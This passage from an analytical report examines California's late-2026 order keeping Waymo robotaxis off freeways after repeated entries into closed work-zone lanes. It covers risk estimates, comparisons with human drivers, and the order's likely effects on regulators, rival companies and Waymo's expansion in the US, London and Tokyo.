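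The DMV had to judge freeway driving, and its definition of an imminent hazard makes no allowance for crashes avoided elsewhere. Waymo doesn't treat its crash record as proof that a given version of its software is ready. It says it decides that through a separate safety case, before the cars carry riders. The DMV would need that kind of evidence for freeways, but Waymo has not published its safety case results for work zones.

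Unlike riders, road workers bear some of the risk of a Waymo trip without choosing it or benefiting from it, and they have little protection except drivers' respect for the lane closure. That doesn't mean Waymo must reduce the risk to zero, because workers never agreed to share the road with drunk or distracted drivers either. Road crews would be better off with robotaxis if they entered closed lanes less often than the drivers they replaced, but the crash record doesn't show whether they do.

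### What 24 incursions without a known collision show

According to Claims Journal, Waymo said there were no reported collisions or injuries from the autumn incursions. It is less clear whether any of the 13 spring incursions led to a collision. The recall report published by NHTSA states that driving at speed in a work zone "increases the potential for collisions", but not whether one happened. Waymo's school bus filing, by contrast, stated that there had been no collisions in the incidents it covered. The omission is probably unimportant, since the federal order would have required Waymo to report any crash with an injury, and no such crash has become public.

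Assume, then, that all 24 incursions ended without a collision. If each has a chance *p* of causing one, and they are independent, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)²⁴. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 12 per cent. The usual shortcut is the rule of three: after *n* trials without an event, the 95 per cent upper limit on the risk is roughly

3/*n* = 3/24 = 1/8.

So the clean record is consistent with a collision in one of every eight incursions, but also with one in every 1,000. At 100 incursions a year, that would mean about 12 collisions a year at the higher rate and one every ten years at the lower. The higher rate would justify an emergency order and the lower one probably wouldn't, but 24 cases are too few to distinguish between them.

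The upper limit is higher than one in eight because the incursions were not independent. Three cars entered the closure near Burlingame, and if the workers there happened to be far from the lane, all three incursions were safer for the same reason. If the 24 incursions took place at only 12 closures and each closure counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in four per closure.

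Better evidence than the crash record must exist, because Waymo's sensors recorded how fast each car was going behind the cones and how close it came to a person. Engineers could use those measurements to estimate the danger without waiting for a car to hit somebody.

### How often do human drivers do this?

Of the 891 people who died in US work zones in 2022, 149 were outside vehicles, a group that would include workers on foot, other pedestrians and cyclists. In yearly surveys by the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, more than half of highway contractors typically report that a vehicle crashed into one of their work zones in the past year.

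Waymo could fairly cite these figures against any suggestion that work zones were safe before robotaxis arrived, but they can't show that its cars do better than human drivers. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, so there was one work-zone death outside a vehicle for every 21 billion miles. Average human drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have about one chance in 80 of causing such a death. Even if Waymo's cars were several times as dangerous to road workers as human drivers are, they would very probably have killed none over that distance.

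A fair comparison would measure how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed lanes per closure they pass, on similar freeways at similar hours. Waymo has not published how many freeway closures its cars pass. There also appears to be no national count of human drivers who enter a closed lane and leave without hitting anything, since they don't file crash reports and have good reason not to mention it.

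Waymo could supply much of the missing data. Its cars record the vehicles around them, so the company could count how many human drivers entered the same closed lanes while its cars were passing. If people entered them more often than Waymos did, the company's case would be far stronger.

Even if the rates were equal, Waymo's cars would be more likely than human drivers to repeat one another's mistakes, because they share software. People mostly make mistakes one at a time, for reasons such as drink, fatigue or a phone. Seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day in May. A road crew that has just seen one robotaxi come through the cones therefore has reason to expect another.

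### Could the ban cause more injuries than it prevents?

The strongest argument against the ban is that human drivers crash more than Waymo's cars do. Riders who can no longer take a Waymo on the freeway must travel another way or stay home, and if they take an Uber, a human will be driving.

The strength of this argument depends on figures that Waymo hasn't published, so the estimate below relies on assumptions. According to Awan, human drivers in 50 large urban areas had fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on ordinary streets as on freeways. The estimate assumes that the same ratio applies to other injury crashes, that Waymo's advantage on streets carries over to freeways, that its cars would drive 20 million freeway miles a year (an invented figure, about a tenth of their driving), and that human drivers take over all those miles.

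| | Any injury | Serious injury or death |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human crashes per million street miles | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| Estimated human crashes per million freeway miles | 1.64 | 0.09 |
| Human crashes in 20 million freeway miles | 33 | 1.8 |
| Crashes Waymo would avoid each year | 27 | 1.7 |
| Risk per incursion at which the pause breaks even | 27% | 1.7% |

The last row assumes 100 incursions a year. At that rate, the pause reduces total injuries only if more than a quarter of incursions would hurt someone. That is well above the one-in-eight upper limit from the rule of three, so on these assumptions the pause probably increases total injuries. For serious injuries, the pause prevents as many as it causes if about one incursion in 60 would badly hurt or kill someone. Twenty-four incursions are too few to rule that out, and a pedestrian hit at freeway speed seldom has only minor injuries.

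The assumptions mostly favour Waymo. Many riders will stay with the company and take the slower route. If all of them did and travelled the same distance, the ban would cause about seven or eight extra injury crashes a year and almost no extra serious ones. Waymo's advantage may also be smaller on freeways, where there are no intersections. On the other hand, the incursion rate might fall as the software improves, and the ban would cause more extra crashes if Waymo's freeway mileage would otherwise have grown.

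Waymo makes a broader version of the argument when it explains why it doesn't wait for perfect technology. It cites a study in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modelled deploying automated cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, deploying earlier prevented more harm. In July, months before the ban, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said the technology should be judged on data from millions of miles rather than by overreaction to "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported.

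Both arguments are much weaker against this order than the strong case they would make against taking Waymo's cars off the road altogether, because the order leaves the cars on city streets, where Waymo has demonstrated its advantage. In its analysis of the first 170 million miles, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days, and most of that benefit should continue. The viral video of Interstate 280 also wasn't the DMV's main reason for the order.

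## Effects on regulation and on Waymo's expansion in the US and abroad

By 5 December 2026, 24 days after the DMV's order, the clearest effect was still the loss of freeway rides in Waymo's five freeway markets. Waymo kept its permits for ordinary streets, and the order did not cancel its plans for new cities. Claims about wider effects on other regulators, rivals and Waymo's growth were mostly predictions, because too little time had passed for new laws or published ride figures.

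### Waymo's plans for the rest of California

On 14 August, three months before the order, California's Public Utilities Commission cleared Waymo to carry passengers in the rest of the Bay Area, in Sacramento, and in Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. The DMV had approved the same areas a year earlier, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Waymo said it would expand gradually, opening San Diego first while it continued testing in Sacramento.

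The order restricts the types of road Waymo's driverless cars can use but does not change those areas. In August, the commission's staff had treated safe driving as the DMV's responsibility, and the commission appears to have taken no action of its own since then.

San Diego lost no service, because Waymo had never offered freeway rides there. In the Bay Area, the ban makes the new territory much less useful, because the Bay Bridge, the direct road between San Francisco and Oakland, is part of Interstate 80. While the order lasts, Waymo could run a service on Oakland's streets but could not sell driverless rides across the bridge.

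San Diego's dispute with Waymo began before the DMV's order. Paoletto's November report links to a September *Newsweek* story headlined "San Diego Cracks Down on Waymo". The order gives cities no new power over robotaxis, but it may help their officials negotiate over airports and other city property, where Waymo needs their agreement.

State legislators had little opportunity to respond with a bill because the two-year session had ended and the new legislature was not due to convene until 7 December. Legislators could close one gap by setting a prompt deadline for reporting incursions to the DMV.

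In August, before the Waymo order, the California Teamsters union sued several state agencies over the rules for self-driving trucks (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). The union does not appear to have commented publicly on the order. Because the court will rule on whether the truck rules are legal, a robotaxi's mistakes may help the union more in politics than in court.

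DiFeliciantonio wrote that the lawsuit could leave the next governor to balance labour concerns against a priority of the technology industry. That governor takes office in January 2027 and appoints the DMV's director. If the restriction is still in force then, the new administration will also decide when Waymo can return to the freeways.

### Arizona, Texas and Florida

California's order has no force in the other three states where Waymo had freeway rides, and their powers differ.

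Texas has the system closest to California's. A law passed in 2025 requires companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless vehicles commercially, and the department can restrict, suspend or revoke that authorisation. Texas could therefore limit Waymo's freeway driving in Austin without stopping its street service.

Arizona relies more on the company's own certification that its cars meet legal requirements, but it has still intervened quickly. In March 2018, Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's self-driving tests eight days after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Unlike Waymo's driverless cars, Uber's car had a backup driver. Arizona also acted after a death, whereas California restricted Waymo before any known injury.

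Florida has allowed driverless cars since 2019 without requiring a deployment permit like California's, and it bars local governments from setting their own rules for them. With no permit to restrict, officials would have to rely on traffic enforcement, negotiation or a new law.

ABC News reported that California had banned Waymo's cars from freeways and that Waymo had suspended freeway driving more widely, but it mentioned no order from another state. Waymo said it had restricted freeway driving elsewhere to "evaluate our performance", according to Paoletto. While that pause lasts, regulators in Arizona, Texas and Florida have little reason to ban its cars from freeways themselves.

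Regulators in other states will face a harder decision if Waymo wants to resume freeway driving before California is satisfied. The Phoenix cars will probably run the same software that California's DMV is still reviewing, and Arizona would have to decide whether Waymo's own approval was enough. The simplest course would be to ask Waymo for the data it gives California. State legislators could also change the rules, but the next regular sessions start in January in Arizona and Texas, and in March in Florida.

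The pause also affects Dallas, where Waymo did not yet offer freeway rides to the public. Waymo said in August that it would soon begin driverless testing on the city's freeways. Its interim measure for the November recall rules that out for now, though the company can still test there with specialists behind the wheel.

### NHTSA and the argument over state powers

NHTSA's known investigations of Waymo in November concerned stopped school buses and the collision with a child in Santa Monica, not closed freeway lanes. Because the work-zone fault returned after Waymo completed the repair, the agency could open a recall query into the June remedy, as it did with the school bus remedy.

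Waymo's second recall makes such a query less urgent, because the company has reported the defect again and kept its driverless cars off freeways. A query could still be useful because NHTSA could use it to require Waymo to provide the tests behind the June software and the speed of each car in the autumn closures, neither of which Waymo has made public.

The case also bears on a long-running debate in Congress over who should regulate automated vehicles. In 2017, the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from setting their own rules on the "design, construction, or performance" of these vehicles. States would have kept their powers over matters such as licensing, insurance and traffic. The Senate never passed the bill, and House members took up a new one with the same name in early 2026.

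Under wording like that of 2017, California could call the DMV's order a licensing decision about where a company may operate. Waymo could answer that the DMV restricted its permit because of how the software performs, which would be a federal matter. A court would have to decide which view was right, or Congress would have to write a clearer rule.

Supporters of federal control can point out that California's order led to a pause in four states, although only one had made a finding. A national company has good reason to want one standard, and conflicting demands from several states could slow a repair. But this case provides stronger evidence for state control, because California acted eight days before Waymo filed its federal recall, and NHTSA had no deployment permit to restrict. If Congress removes the states' power to restrict deployment permits, it should give a federal agency a way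 to act as quickly.

It isn't clear whether any member of Congress has cited the order in this debate. Neither the DMV nor Waymo mentioned federal legislation in the statements ABC News quotes. Any federal bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### London

In April 2026, Waymo began automated driving in London with trained specialists behind the wheel, and said it intended to offer driverless rides there within the year (Waymo, 2026). Staff had first driven the cars manually for tens of thousands of miles there, and Waymo used this driving to train its software in a simulation of the city.

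That timetable was in doubt well before the California order. Since 15 May, companies have been able to apply for an Automated Passenger Services permit, which can cover a taxi-like service without a driver. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs the scheme. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process by 4 September. A taxi-like service in London also needs consent from Transport for London, the local licensing authority.

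Uber and the British company Wayve found a quicker way to start carrying passengers by launching a paid service on 3 September under ordinary private hire rules. Every car has a licensed driver who is legally responsible for the whole journey. Waymo could in principle do the same, but it would then have to pay drivers, a cost that robotaxis are meant to remove.

Fast roads matter less in central London than in Los Angeles or Phoenix. Motorways, Britain's equivalent of freeways, run mostly through outer London and beyond, so Waymo could serve the centre without them, though they would be useful for airport trips. Waymo's April mileage figure covers "London roads" as a whole, and it is unclear whether the first driverless service would include motorways.

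The British motoring magazine Auto Express covered the pause on 18 November in Robinson's *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026), whose headline also asks what the move means for the UK. No British official appears to have cited California's order publicly.

British regulators should still ask about the failures at roadworks. In April, Waymo wrote that its approach ensured that its software "safely generalises to new environments". The autumn incursions cast doubt on that claim for roadworks, because the cars failed at closures in a country where Waymo had driven for years. London's roadworks use different signs and layouts, and good results on the city's open streets would not show that the cars can handle them. Lower speeds on those streets would make a mistake less dangerous than on a freeway, but there are also more people on foot.

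### Tokyo and the Toyota service

Waymo has two plans in Japan. On 15 September it announced that it would start a driverless service in Tokyo in 2027 with Nihon Kotsu, the country's largest taxi operator, and GO, a taxi app. Customers will be able to book through GO or Waymo's own app. The service will begin with a small fleet and grow to about 100 cars in the main central districts.

Waymo supplies the driving system and fleet-management technology, Nihon Kotsu runs the depots and daily operations, and GO designs the service and deals with local taxi operators, according to 青山 (2026), in *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务*. The launch date depends on approval from national and local regulators and on further validation of the technology and the joint operation.

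News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027* reported that tests have run in seven Tokyo wards since April 2025, with Nihon Kotsu drivers on board. The partners were still seeking permits in September, according to a report on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). In Japan, the national government must approve the automated vehicle, and the prefecture's public safety commission must permit it to operate without a driver. Tokyo's commission can therefore examine the conditions of the service, including the roads it uses.

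Under the second plan, Waymo and Toyota will begin testing automated versions of the bZ4X, an electric SUV, in Japan in 2027, according to *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan* (Moon, 2026). They intend to start a service the same year but had not decided where, News On Japan reported on 30 October in *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*. Testing and launching in the same year would leave little time to repeat the work if regulators found a problem.

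A service could be useful in central Tokyo without using expressways, but it might need them in a more spread-out area. 青山's account of the Tokyo plan describes coverage by district and does not mention expressways.

Both announcements came before 11 November, so neither could reflect the California order. It isn't clear whether Japanese officials have considered the order since. They have time to consider it before the planned launches, and by then they should also know whether Waymo has satisfied the DMV.

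### Other robotaxis and driverless trucks

The order changed only Waymo's permit. Uber and Lyft probably gained the most in the short term, because their human drivers can still use the freeways and can take trips that are now too slow in a Waymo. It is not known how large this shift is or whether any other robotaxi company has gained.

One way to reduce the risk is to put a safety employee in the driver's seat. Tesla did this in Austin in September 2025 for trips that used freeways, moving the employee over from the passenger seat. An employee who is paying attention can steer away from a row of cones that the software has missed. This protection is expensive, and it makes it hard to judge how the software would behave alone.

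Zoox would find an order like the one Waymo received harder to work under. Its purpose-built robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a specialist cannot sit at the controls during freeway tests. Zoox would have to test with its fleet of ordinary SUVs, then show that the results apply to a vehicle with a different shape and brakes.

Driverless truck companies have the most to lose if regulators apply the same reasoning to them. A robotaxi barred from freeways can take ordinary streets, but a long-distance truck cannot. Aurora, for example, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, a trip of more than 200 miles that makes commercial sense only by freeway. If Texas restricted a truck company as California restricted Waymo, the company would have to stop its driverless runs on such routes.

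A truck's mistake could also do more damage. A fully loaded truck can legally weigh 80,000 pounds, around 16 times as much as one of Waymo's Jaguars, so it has around 16 times the kinetic energy at the same speed. Regulators could reasonably demand more evidence about work zones before they let trucks drive without a person on board.

California had just begun accepting applications to test heavy driverless trucks, under the rules that the Teamsters are challenging. The DMV can now ask applicants how their software recognises a closed lane and what it does after entering one by mistake. Waymo's record is a good reason to ask before the trucks are on the road, but the DMV has not announced any such change to the permit process.

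### The cost to Waymo's business

Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto, but those areas hold most of its cars, at least 3,100 by Bloomberg's estimates. A much smaller share of rides used a freeway, because customers needed Waymo's approval for freeway access and many trips were too short to benefit.

Longer trips tie up cars. If Waymo wants to provide the same rides as before, the number of extra cars it needs is about

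E = N × f × (k − 1),

where N is the number of cars in the freeway markets, f the share of their working time that went on freeway trips, and k the time those trips take on streets divided by the time they took by freeway. Waymo has not published f. If it was 10 per cent and the trips now take 50 per cent longer, Waymo needs 155 extra cars. If they take twice as long, it needs 310, or about 7 per cent of the 4,488 cars in the November recalls.

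That would hurt the business noticeably but not threaten it. In practice, some riders will switch to Uber or Lyft, which will free up cars but lose Waymo the fares from some of its longest trips. Cars will also take longer to drive empty to their next customer, and this estimate includes that delay only if f counts the time cars spend driving empty.

The ride reports that Waymo files with California's Public Utilities Commission should give the first real evidence of the order's effect. The figures for the last quarter of 2026 will cover about six weeks before the order and seven after it, but holiday travel and a growing fleet could hide a small drop in rides. Alphabet's accounts are unlikely to show whether there was one, because the company combines Waymo's results with those of several smaller businesses.

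Waymo was also behind its growth target before the order. It aimed to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, according to the Semafor report that Stumpf cited, and on 19 November it was about 3,500 short. The order did not limit the size of the fleet and cannot explain a gap that large. The order may still slow later growth if engineers who would have prepared new cities have to work on freeway closures instead.

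### Did the DMV act too late or go too far?

Much of what critics and supporters of robotaxis said before November was about California's regulators in general. Steven Greenhut's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), published in September by the free-market R Street Institute, called the state's government "notorious for its slow-moving and bureaucratic permitting processes" but welcomed the commission's August approval. A year earlier, State Senator Dave Cortese had warned that Waymo was expanding too fast with too little local control.

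The case that regulation worked is fairly strong. The DMV found a fault that Waymo had already failed to fix once, and it acted before the fault was known to have injured anyone. Its new power to restrict a permit probably helped, because the DMV might have hesitated longer if it had needed to take every driverless Waymo off the streets.

People who think the order is excessive can argue that it replaces Waymo's cars with less safe human drivers and that it applies even to freeways without roadworks. The first argument depends on freeway crash figures that Waymo has not published. The second is a reason for the DMV to relax the ban in stages, perhaps starting with routes that have no planned closures.

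The complaint that the DMV acted late is more convincing, but it applies better to July than to November. The DMV imposed the statewide restriction six days after the Burlingame incursion, which is quick. In July, however, Waymo was about to put riders back on the freeways after 13 incursions, and it had not published the test results for its repair. The cars were already off the freeways, so the DMV could have asked for those results with little disruption to riders. It has not said that it did, and within about three months Waymo's cars were again driving into closed lanes.
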